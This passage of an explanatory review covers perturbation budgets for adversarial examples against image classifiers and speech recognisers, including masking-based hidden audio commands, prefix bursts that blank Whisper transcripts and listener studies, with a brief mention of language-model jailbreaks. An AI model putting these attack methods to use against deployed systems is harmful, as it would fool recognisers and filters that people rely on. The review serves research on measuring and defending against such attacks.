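# Perturbation budgets beyond images: audio, text and language-model jailbreaks

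## What a perturbation budget does for image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied cases come from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "frog" or "truck". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a good classifier labelled correctly, changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, and got different labels back.

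Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A small colour thumbnail has 3,072 numbers. If each ranges from 0 to 1, shifting them all by 0.03 raises the total by about 90m. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

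An attacker who may change a picture of a frog without limit can paint a truck over it, and "truck" is then the correct label. Researchers therefore state a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. The budget is part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attackers who want any wrong label from those who want a particular one. It also distinguishes attackers who know everything about the model, including its internal parameters (a white-box setting), from those who can only send it inputs and see the outputs (a black-box setting). The paper points out that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute by experiment or trivially refuted by any experiment. An attack that goes beyond a defence's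 threat model may be useful research, but it does not break the defence.

### The condition and the number 8/255

Call the unaltered picture the reference input, x, and its correct label y. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change made to any single number in the input, here one colour value of one pixel. If ε (epsilon) sets the size of the budget, a classifier f is robust at x when

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

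One failing x′ anywhere inside the budget breaks the condition. The share of test pictures that satisfy it is the model's robust accuracy.

The usual ε is 8/255. A digital image normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows each value to shift by up to eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. The ℓ∞ norm limits the largest change to any value, regardless of how many values change. Brightening the whole picture by eight levels is therefore within the budget, but an invisible change of nine levels to a single value exceeds it.

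CIFAR-10, the standard test set, consists of 32×32 colour thumbnails in ten classes. Each thumbnail has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and each value has 17 permitted settings (eight down, eight up, or unchanged). That makes 17^3072 permitted variants of one picture, roughly 10^3780. (This ignores clipping: a value already near 0 or 255 has less room to move.)

A perturbation budget permits too many altered images to test them all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead look for upper and lower bounds. An attack searches the permitted images, usually by calculating which change to each pixel most increases the model's error, taking a small step in that direction, and pulling back any value that exceeds the budget.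 If the attack finds an image that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust on that input. If it finds none, the attack may have been too weak, so attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no attack within a stated budget changes the model's decision on a given input.

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument supports a budget much smaller than 8/255. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so they reasoned that a sensible classifier should not react to changes below that size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and defended ℓ∞ limits on the ground that the permitted set should capture perceptual similarity. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then fixed 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class sibling CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet,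 a collection of larger photographs. Croce and colleagues took these thresholds from earlier work and assumed that the true label should stay the same within them. The choice of eight is therefore largely inherited, and some users mean it to preserve perceptual similarity while others mean it to preserve the true label.

In fact it has four jobs:

- It stands in for "the correct answer has not changed".
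- It stands in for "a person would not notice".
- It lets researchers compare attacks and defences.
- It gives adversarial training and certificates a defined set to work on.

A budget can do some of these well and others badly, as it does even for images, so anyone who proposes one for audio or text has to check all four.

### The correct answer, and what a person notices

An 8/255 change to a CIFAR-10 picture usually leaves its correct label unchanged, but sometimes it doesn't. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that classified 74% of attacked pictures correctly, then asked people to label the ones that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because about one attacked picture in ten no longer fits its original label.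 If that is right, a model could get a perfect score on this benchmark only by giving some labels that people reject. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases within the same budget, in which both the model and human observers labelled an altered picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain.

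Better defences seem to weaken the assumption behind the perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that pictures altered to attack a network fool people more easily when the network has had robustness training.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that alter what a person reads but leave the model's answer the same. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits for which researchers use far larger budgets. At ε = 0.3 of the brightness range, their automated method made people read a different digit in 21% of cases. At ε = 0.4, automated changes did so in 37% of cases and changes made by hand in 88%. One model was certified to keep its answer under any change within ε = 0.4 for 87% of the test digits. On the altered digits, it agreed with human labellers 60% of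 the time for the automated changes and 12% for the manual ones. The certificate was valid, but the budget allowed changes that turned one digit into another, so in many cases it guaranteed the wrong answer.

They also prove that a distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier if it always placed inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. This result applies well beyond digits, so nobody should expect a budget to track the correct answer exactly, but one can ask how often it fails.

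A person may still notice a change of 8/255. In the user study of *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to pick out the altered version of high-resolution face photographs, with 30 pairs for each budget. They failed 65% of the time at 4/255, 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255, and the paper treats only the 4/255 result as chance level. The survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed participants an 8/255 picture as an example of a *highly* perturbed image before they judged 50 others. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, avoids the word "imperceptible" even for its 8/255 pictures, because an ℓ∞ bound alone does not measure how distorted a picture looks. Unsuspecting viewers would presumably miss more changes than participants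 in such studies, who know to look for them. Still, calling 8/255 changes "imperceptible" requires evidence for the images in question.

The limit can also allow changes that mislead people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed CIFAR-10 pictures to 99 people in three groups. Those who saw unaltered pictures labelled 91% correctly. A second group saw pictures that had been altered to fool a model while still looking natural, and labelled 79% correctly. The third saw pictures altered by the same maximum amount but designed to mislead people as well, and labelled 36% correctly. Their ε was 0.1, about three times 8/255, so the figures do not carry over directly, and they concede that a lower threshold might not fool people at all. But a lower threshold would still exclude some changes that leave a picture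 looking the same. A slight rotation or shift that people would not notice in a thumbnail can change some colour value by 0.87 of the full range, nearly 28 times what 8/255 allows.

### Comparison, training and proof

The 8/255 budget has worked much better as a benchmark. It hardly matters whether eight is the right number, provided everyone uses it. RobustBench runs the same ensemble of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every submitted model. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. The leaderboard now lists 98 models at 8/255, and the most robust reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered pictures, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right. Measured against a human ceiling near 90%, the most robust model's remaining gap is about 15 points rather than 25.

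A fixed budget also allows forecasts. Bartoldson and colleagues could fit curves relating robustness to model size, data and training computation only because ε was constant. From these curves, they estimated that reaching human-level performance by scale alone would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs (floating-point arithmetic operations).

Robust accuracies are comparable only when the budgets are the same. RobustBench has a second CIFAR-10 track that limits the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between two pictures, to 0.5. In Bunzel's tables, the *average* model on that track has a robust accuracy of 76.36%, above the *best* model on the ℓ∞ track. This doesn't show that the ℓ2 models are better, because they face a weaker attacker. Comparisons within a single track can also mislead if an attack exceeds the budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors* concerns a defence that earlier attacks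 had apparently reduced to near-zero robustness on CIFAR-100, using changes substantially larger than the budget allowed. With the limit properly enforced, the note gives a preliminary figure above 20%.

Adversarial training depends on the budget even more directly. It means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another, where θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the change and L for the model's error:

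choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

For each training picture, an attack first searches the permitted set for the change that most increases the classifier's error. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the error on the altered picture. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an attack of seven steps, each of two brightness levels, and changed no value by more than eight levels from the original. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one. The inner maximum is meaningful only if the change is limited. As Mądry and colleagues observe, an attacker who can move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniform grey, and no classifier could then identify the original picture's class.

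The altered picture keeps the label y. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points", so nobody has to look at the new pictures to label them. The method therefore assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label. Where the copied label is wrong, the model is trained to give the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues found that their more robust MNIST models more often gave the altered digits different labels than people did.

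### Whether the attacker exists

In the attacks described so far, the attacker slightly changes somebody else's picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked who would actually attack this way. They sorted attackers by "action space" (the inputs an attacker may submit) and looked for a realistic case of each.

| Action space | Starting point | What the attacker must respect | Realistic case |
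|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given example | No person can tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given example | The content survives, however obvious the change | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The input looks or sounds real to a person | A voice-assistant command concealed in an innocent-sounding advertisement |
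| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | The input carries a certain payload | Email spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Attacks on language models mostly belong near the bottom of this table. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a safety-trained model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite 8/255 as an example of a simple threat model. They observe that researchers almost always leave jailbreak attackers unbounded, since a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever text the attacker began with.

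Gilmer and colleagues object that small-perturbation limits rarely match the constraints on a real attacker. They counted well over fifty papers that defended against changes that are small in an ℓp norm, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and many of these papers cited security as a motivation. They found the usual motivating examples unrealistic. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Malware authors do not limit themselves to tiny edits of a randomly chosen malicious program. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the result.

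They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an ordinary mistake. It sounds like a joke, but it bites, because robustness training tends to increase ordinary mistakes. On Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures against 0.5% for the best ordinary model, so this lazy attacker does about thirteen times better against the defended system. (Part of that gap comes from the models' designs and not from the training. Across the whole track, the average cost in accuracy falls from 12 points to 7.6 when Bunzel compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.)

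The standard reply is that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues grant that the ℓp threat model is "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. Croce and colleagues make the same argument for their leaderboard. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the critique and the reply by Carlini and colleagues. According to the critique, ℓp examples were intended in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

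The reply seems right when a model fails the small-budget test. An attacker who may redraw the whole background of a picture may also shift every pixel by eight levels, so the larger set of allowed changes includes the smaller one, except where the small change alters the correct answer. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about how a model handles the larger set. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried within its budget of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues then altered only the background pixels, by any amount, and the same model got none of the pictures right. Drawing a single random line across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six tries.

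## Setting a loudness limit for audio and checking it against listeners

A digital recording, like a digital picture, is a list of numbers. Each number, called a sample, gives the height of the sound wave at one instant. Speech files commonly hold 16,000 samples a second, each a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. The ℓ∞ norm works for audio without adaptation and measures the largest change made to any one sample.

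Audio attacks have several kinds of target, including systems that identify the speaker and speech recognisers, which turn a recording into text. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, added faint noise to recordings so that a recogniser called DeepSpeech wrote down a sentence of their choosing. They knew that they were borrowing their measure of size from image research. Most people there had settled on ℓp norms and usually on ℓ∞, they noted, and they followed the convention. Their one change was to give the result in decibels, relative to the original:

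dB(x) = the maximum over i of 20 · log10 |x_i|

dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

x is the original waveform and δ is the sound added to it. The relative loudness dB_x(δ) is the peak level of the added sound minus the peak level of the original, so a more negative value means the added sound is quieter. Each 20 dB difference is a factor of ten in amplitude.

Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on the first 100 test clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and gave each clip ten wrong target phrases. The attack was white-box, and they fed the altered files straight into the recogniser. It produced the exact target phrase every time. The mean relative loudness of the perturbation was −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. They compare 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

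RobustBench fixes the size of the change at 8/255 and counts how often attacks succeed, whereas Carlini and Wagner required success and looked for the smallest change, so their −31 dB is a mean of the sizes they found. Their attack starts with a generous limit, finds a change that works, lowers the limit and repeats until it finds no further solution. Each clip therefore ends up with its own limit, from about 18% of the clip's peak at one end of the interval to 0.6% at the other. If the sizes are spread evenly around the mean, a fixed budget of −31 dB would have stopped about half of these attacks.

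The size of the perturbation also depends on what the attacker wants. Each extra character in the target phrase made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Hiding speech in five-second clips of classical music required a perturbation of −20 dB on average, and fitting in 50 characters a second, the most DeepSpeech can output, required −18 dB. A refined attack reached −38 dB, but it was guaranteed to work only when the recogniser used a simpler method of choosing its final text.

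### Why −31 dB is not the audio version of 8/255

An amplitude ratio of −31 dB is 10^(−31/20) = 0.028, or 2.8% of the clip's peak. The image budget 8/255 is 3.1% of the pixel range, or 20 · log10(8/255) = −30 dB. These values are close, but the audio budget is relative to the clip's peak and the image budget is relative to the full pixel range.

Every picture has the same pixel range, so dark and bright pictures both get eight levels. The audio limit is a share of the loudest sample in the clip. At −31 dB, each sample can move by about 920 levels if the clip reaches full scale, but only about 92 if the same sentence is recorded at a tenth of the volume. A smaller mismatch is that the pixel's 3.1% is a share of the whole range, while a sound wave swings above and below zero, so 2.8% of its peak is only about 1.4% of the distance from top to bottom.

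Many audio papers instead use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares average power:

SNR = 10 · log10( P(x) / P(δ) )

P is the mean of the squared samples. The original is now on top of the fraction, so the sign convention is reversed: a quieter addition has a *higher* SNR but a *lower* dB_x(δ). It is tempting to just flip the sign, but peak and average are different things. Write C for the gap in decibels between a sound's peak and its average (root-mean-square) level. Then

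SNR = −dB_x(δ) + C(δ) − C(x).

If a five-second clip has an average level a tenth of its peak, C(x) is 20 dB. Two attackers who each have a peak budget of −31 dB can produce very different SNRs on this clip. If one moves every sample by the full amount, C(δ) is zero and the SNR is 11 dB. If the other adds a single click, one sample long, C(δ) is 49 dB, because the clip has 80,000 samples, and the SNR is 60 dB. The first attacker adds 80,000 times as much power as the second. Converting between the peak budget and the SNR therefore requires the waveforms, or at least both values of C.

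Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, report both ℓ∞ limits and signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) for their attacks on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. On a scale where full volume is 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.005 gave an average SNR of 38 dB, and a limit of 0.0015 gave 49 dB. These averages apply only to their clips and their attack.

They measured damage by word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100%. On unaltered clips, the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 1.6%. Random noise as powerful as the speech raised this to 32.6%. Adversarial noise at an SNR of 35 dB, which has about 1/3,000 of the speech's power, raised it to 45.3%. The same attack raised the smallest English-only model's rate from 3.4%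 to 99%. Whisper coped with random noise much better than a conventionally trained model did, but had little or no advantage against the attack.

Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper produce a chosen sentence, on 17 clips. They say they count an attack as successful only if its SNR is above 30 dB. Yet for the largest model they list a success rate of 82% at an average SNR of 26.6 dB, so it isn't clear how many of those successes met the stated limit. When a paper reports success rate and average perturbation size separately, it is worth checking whether the successful attacks stayed within the limit.

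One technical advantage of SNR is that, for a given clip, an SNR limit is a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the change, and there are certificates for ℓ2 limits. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to every input before the model processes it. When Olivier and Raj tried this on Whisper's "base" model, the word error rate under attack at 35 dB fell from 90% to 36%, but the error rate on unaltered speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%.

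### Letting the original sound hide the change

Neither measure has much to do with hearing. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, and MP3 compression relies on it to throw away parts of a recording that nobody would miss. An attacker can put noise in the same places. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their hearing thresholds directly from the MP3 standard. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, dropped the ℓp limit in favour of a similar model of hearing. Their calculation goes as follows:

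1. Cut the original into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second each, and compute the power at each frequency in each window.
2. Shift the scale so that the loudest frequency sits at 96 dB. (Nobody knows how loudly a listener will play the clip, so the level has to be an assumption.)
3. Find the maskers. A masker is a local peak in the spectrum that a person could hear in silence and that has no stronger neighbour within half a Bark, a unit of frequency based on how the ear separates tones.
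4. Give each masker a curve that slopes down on both sides of its frequency. The masker hides whatever lies under the curve.
5. Combine these curves with the threshold of hearing in silence. The result is the masking threshold θ(k), the level below which the original hides an added sound at frequency k.
6. Compute the power of the added sound on the same scale and compare it with θ(k).

These settings give about 32,000 separate limits per second of audio, all derived from the original clip. The added sound can be loud where the original is loud at a nearby frequency, but must be very quiet elsewhere.

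Neither group enforces the thresholds strictly, however. Schönherr and colleagues first require the change to stay below the threshold at every time and frequency, then add an allowance because the thresholds are tight. Their preferred allowance of 20 dB lets the change exceed the threshold by up to a factor of ten in amplitude. Larger allowances made the attack much more accurate after 500 steps of optimisation on speech clips. The word error rate between the recogniser's output and the target phrase was 138% with no allowance, 36% with 20 dB, 11% with 40 dB and 2% with no thresholds at all. With up to 5,000 steps, though, the attack succeeded in at least 91 of 100 cases in every setting they tried.

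Qin and colleagues use a penalty. They first find a small change that fools the recogniser under an ordinary ℓ∞ limit. Then they remove that limit and minimise

(error in producing the target) + α · (average amount by which the added sound exceeds θ).

They raise the weight α when the attack succeeds and lower it when the attack fails. This procedure does not ensure that the final sound is below the threshold everywhere. Recent work is no stricter. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) combines a masking threshold, an allowance of up to 40 dB and a separate ℓ2 limit. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) again uses a weighted penalty. To know the budget of an attack that uses psychoacoustic masking, a reader therefore needs the allowance, or a measurement of how far the finished sound exceeds the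 threshold.

Schönherr and colleagues report a measure of audible excess, which gives a different ranking of speech attacks from SNR. By this measure, attacks with no allowance were less noticeable than those with a 20 dB allowance (3.1 dB against 5.5 dB), although they were noisier by SNR (19.4 dB against 21.8 dB).

### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked each to complete 20 tasks while wearing headphones. Some heard one clip and said whether it had any background noise. Others heard two clips and either picked the more natural one or said whether the two were identical. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, asked 25 colleagues and friends similar questions. Their attacks targeted a different recogniser and used a somewhat more detailed model of masking.

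Both groups tested two distinct kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker feeds the file directly into the recogniser. In the second, the sound must still work after being played through a loudspeaker and echoing around a room, which requires a stronger change.

| Study and answer | Kind of attack | Unaltered clip | Attack with an ordinary norm | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues: "there is noise" | Fed directly | 19% | 66% | 23% |
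| Qin and colleagues: "there is noise" | Made robust to rooms | 6% | 100% | 83% |
| Qin and colleagues: "identical to the original" | Fed directly | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Qin and colleagues: "identical to the original" | Made robust to rooms | not repeated | 5% | 29% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues: "the clip is clean" | Fed directly | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues: "the clip is clean" | Made robust to rooms | 82% | 2% | 6% |

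For audio fed in directly, masking made the changes much harder to hear. Qin and colleagues compared it with Carlini and Wagner's norm-based attack. Carlini and Wagner had called their changes nearly inaudible, but 66% of listeners heard noise in them. With masking, the share who heard noise was statistically indistinguishable from the share for clean speech. When listeners had both versions, they preferred the clean clip 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Masking worked less well for Ettenhofer and colleagues, most of whose listeners still noticed something wrong.

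Listeners can usually hear audio attacks that are built to work when played in a room. Masking made these attacks less unpleasant, but 83% of Qin and colleagues' listeners still heard noise. The extra noise also added only limited robustness. About half of the masked attacks worked in *simulated* rooms, where attacks designed to be fed directly to the recogniser never did. Ettenhofer and colleagues used a real loudspeaker and microphone half a metre apart in a small office, and at first none of their attacks produced the exact target phrase. After they narrowed the simulated echoes to a range that suited the office, 8.4% did. A paper shows that an attack is both imperceptible and dangerous in the real world only if it tests both on the same kind of file.

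The study by Ettenhofer and colleagues is also the clearest evidence against SNR as a measure of what people notice. Their masked attack had an average SNR of 7 dB, compared with 23 dB for the norm-based attack. The masked attack added nearly 40 times as much noise power, yet listeners were more than twice as likely to call its audio clean.

As the table shows, Qin and colleagues' listeners heard noise in 19% of unaltered clips in one study and 6% in the other. The researchers think people recognise clean clips more easily when they have just heard obviously noisy ones. A figure such as "23% heard noise" therefore means little without the clean baseline from the same session.

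Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests, using only audio fed directly to the recognizer. In the first, 22 listeners in a soundproofed room typed out what they heard in 21 clips. Their word error rate was 12.59% for original clips and 12.61% for altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden command. This shows that the words remained intelligible, but not that the noise was inaudible. In the second, 30 other listeners took a MUSHRA test, a standard procedure for rating several versions of a sound from 0 to 100, with the unaltered original hidden among them. They rated the masked attacks above attacks without masking but usually below the original. In one of the nine sets, a recording of birdsong, the masked attacks often scored over 80 and close to the original.

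A limit on the loudness of an audio change is a fairly good proxy for whether the correct answer stays the same. All of Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners transcribed the altered speech correctly. The limit is a much worse proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

### Noise in the pauses

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, looked at why the loudness limit fails. They found that earlier papers on speech accepted a relative loudness below −32 dB, so they made attacks comfortably below that level and played them to people.

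Vadillo and Santana used one-second recordings of spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". They built universal perturbations, each a single sound meant to fool the model when added to any recording of a given command. They chose this kind because it needs to be stronger than perturbations made for single clips, which had seemed to them plainly imperceptible. Apart from recordings of silence, the perturbation's mean loudness relative to the clip was below −40 dB for every command, and it was below −32 dB in at least 89% of clips.

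Then they split each clip into a vocal part, which was the continuous stretch containing 95% of the clip's energy, and background, and measured the two separately. They compared average amplitudes as well as peaks. In the vocal part, nearly all the changes stayed well below −32 dB. In the background, most exceeded −32 dB on the average measure, and about half exceeded −20 dB.

dB_x(δ) compares the loudest moment of the added sound with the loudest moment of the speech, which is in the middle of a vowel. A steady hiss may be much quieter than that vowel and still be obvious in the gap before the word starts. The page of sound samples for *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* has a clip that measures −32 dB by the usual method but −7 dB in its background part, where the added sound has about 45% of the amplitude of the background. Another clip measures −40 dB overall and −19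 dB in the background.

In the preprint, 18 people took an ABX test, in which they heard a clean clip and an altered one in either order, then heard one of the two again and said which it was. They were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones, where guessing would give 50%. Each figure rests on only 36 trials, but the gap between medium and loud is too wide to be chance. Part of the gap follows from the design, because an added sound of fixed size is louder relative to a quiet clip, and dB_x(δ) would reflect that part. The sample clips are better evidence against the measure itself. The listeners understood the words well, misidentifying only 13 of 216 commands, and nine of those 13 were unaltered.

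The journal version, *On the human evaluation of universal audio adversarial perturbations* (2022), had 36 participants, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021). Vadillo says there that the problem remains open and that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures. For speech, at least, an easy improvement is to measure the pauses separately and apply the limit to them too.

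Practice since then has been mixed. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) still treats attacks with a higher SNR as harder to hear. *TransferBreaker* (2026) holds its attacks to an SNR of 27 dB, so that the added sound has about 1/500 of the speech's energy, and checks roughly four hours of the resulting audio with automatic quality scores. The audio scores 0.97 for intelligibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 3.0 for perceived quality, on a scale with a maximum of about 4.5. The paper attributes the loss of quality mainly to a hiss that remains in the silences between words, which is consistent with the judgments of Vadillo and Santana's listeners.

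*GhostWord* (2026) studies a different threat, in which an attacker plants a sound in training data so that it later triggers a chosen error. The paper acknowledges that SNR doesn't directly reflect perception, and it reports a test of 20 listeners on 50 clips. The listeners had to pick which of three words had been altered, or say that none had, and they were right 42.4% of the time. The paper calls this only modestly above chance, which seems to understate the result, since guessing among four answers would give 25%.

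The strength of the attack also matters. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) notes that in earlier user studies, norm limits seemed good enough for modest goals, such as defeating a speaker-verification system or changing a single word. Those limits may leave too little room to impose a whole chosen sentence, and people can sometimes hear changes of that kind even when they are masked. A finding that a weak attack is inaudible therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for a strong one.

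### Making the recogniser ignore what people cannot hear

Defenders can also use the masking threshold. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) argue that a recogniser shouldn't use sounds that people can't hear. Goodfellow and colleagues applied much the same reasoning to 8-bit images.

An ordinary speech recogniser uses parts of the audio that people can't hear. When Eisenhofer and colleagues removed these parts from clean speech, the word error rate of Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, rose from 5.9% to 8.7%. Their defence, Dompteur, removes every component of the input that falls below the masking threshold, along with everything outside 200–7,000 Hz, and retrains the recogniser on the filtered speech. The retrained recogniser had an error rate of 6.1%. Adding a margin to the threshold can make the filter remove slightly audible sounds as well.

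Eisenhofer and colleagues set no perturbation budget in their threat model, because an attacker can always replace the recording with the spoken command itself, so no limit on size describes what a real attacker can do. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the system, including the filter, and measured how much noise a successful attack needed. They measured the noise by segmental SNR, which computes the signal-to-noise ratio for each 16-millisecond slice and averages the results, so quiet moments count as much as loud ones. They attacked 50 clips and kept the least noisy successful attack for each.

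| System under attack | Successful attacks (of 50) | Mean segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, no margin | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 0 | – |

A negative value means that the added noise is stronger than the speech. The paper's main result is that Dompteur forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This figure compares the masked attack on Kaldi with the attack on Dompteur at a 12 dB margin, so it depends on the only two clips for which the second attack worked. The 6 dB margin gives a more reliable comparison, with 46 successful attacks and about 13 dB more noise. The strongest filter stopped every attack the researchers tried, but it raised the error rate on ordinary speech to 7.8%.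 They caution that other clips or better attacks might still get through.

Because segmental SNR is only a proxy for what listeners hear, Eisenhofer and colleagues also ran a MUSHRA test with 355 people recruited online, who rated two sets each of speech, music and birdsong. They used the cleanest-sounding attacks on the 12 dB system, which favours the attacker. The version played explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. Those percentages cover all six versions in each set, including the untouched original and a deliberately spoiled one, so they overstate what the study shows about Dompteur. The researchers conclude that listeners can easily tell attacks on Dompteur from clean audio and from attacks on Kaldi.

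Dompteur thus aims to make attacks audible rather than prevent them. This helps only if someone hears the noise and realises it is an attack, so it doesn't protect a recogniser that transcribes uploaded files with nobody listening.

### When there is no original underneath

All these measures compare an altered sound with the original at the same moment, and some newer attacks give them nothing useful to compare.

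One kind of attack puts a short burst of sound before the speech. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) studied bursts that make Whisper return an empty transcript for almost any recording that follows. They set absolute limits on the burst's amplitude and duration, because no speech masks it and its relative loudness depends on a recording the attacker may never have heard. Earlier work had recommended 0.02 of full volume and 0.64 seconds. Wong and Shen found that about 0.005 and 0.4 seconds were nearly as effective on two of the smaller Whisper models. This lowers the peak from −34 to −46 decibels, measured relative to full volume rather than to the speech. They present this as making the attack less audible, which it surely does, but they ran no listening test to check whether people still hear it.

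Another kind of attack rebuilds the speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters a compact description of the voice and generates a new waveform from it. The difference between the old and new waveforms is then a poor measure of audible change. For example, turning a waveform upside down changes every sample by twice its own value, so dB_x(δ) is +6 dB and the SNR is −6 dB, yet listeners generally cannot hear the difference. Instead of a waveform limit, the attack uses penalties meant to keep the result sounding like the original. It still caused a word error rate of 78% when played through a real loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones. As one example of closeness to the original, the paper gives a single clip whose frequency pattern correlates at 0.97 with that of the clean version, but this does not replace a listening test.

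*GhostPrefix* (2026) tested whether the sounds it placed before speech seemed ordinary to listeners, rather than whether they were inaudible. It mixed its attack sounds with traffic noise, alarms, notification tones and door knocks, and played them to 20 people who believed that all the clips were recordings of everyday life. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of input non-suspicious. The listener may hear it clearly as long as it passes for something ordinary, so the limit can't be expressed in decibels.

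## Counting character and word edits in text

Text can't be changed by a tiny amount the way audio or an image can. A pixel's colour value can go from 120 to 121, but a letter can only become a different letter. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a paper on attacks against commercial text services, gives the example that adding 1 to "dog" is meaningless. It adds that people and spell checkers easily catch small changes to text, and that changing one letter can change the meaning of a sentence, as when "I hate you" becomes "I ate you".

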